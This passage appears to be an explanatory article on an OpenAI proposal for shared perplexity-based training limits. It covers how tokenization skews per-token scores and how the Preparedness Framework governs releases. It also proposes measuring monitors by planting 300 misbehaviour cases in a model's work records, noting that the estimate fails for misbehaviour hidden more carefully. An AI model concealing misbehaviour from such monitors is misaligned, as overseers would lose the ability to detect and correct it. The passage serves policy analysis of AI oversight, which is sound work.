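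A limit on this score would be easy to misapply. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per piece. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 100. The one that divides the passage into 125 pieces scores 0.80 per piece, while the one that divides it into 150 scores 0.67 and would seem to have passed the range Pachocki worries about. Developers could correct for this by dividing the total by the length of the text instead. They would find it harder to correct for training after the text-prediction stage, which makes models much more capable without improving the score.

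OpenAI already had a rule of this kind for its own models. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The new proposal would extend the principle to competitors, so that a cautious company wouldn't fall behind. No other developer had publicly agreed to perplexity limits when Pachocki proposed them.

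The proposal doesn't define "sufficient". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, and the text of 30 November doesn't add either. It also doesn't name a test that would show a model can be monitored, or anyone to judge the result. InfoCom points out that it leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI says that applying the standards will inevitably take some judgement, and that society must decide how far AI should surpass people.

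Developers could already write a stricter criterion for monitoring. An outside team could plant 300 cases of misbehaviour in the records of a model's work and see how many the monitors catch. If they caught all 300, with few false alarms, the rule of three would put their miss rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That would hold only for misbehaviour that was similar to the planted cases and no more carefully hidden. The developers would still have to agree, before anyone saw the results, on who plants the cases and how many misses are too many.
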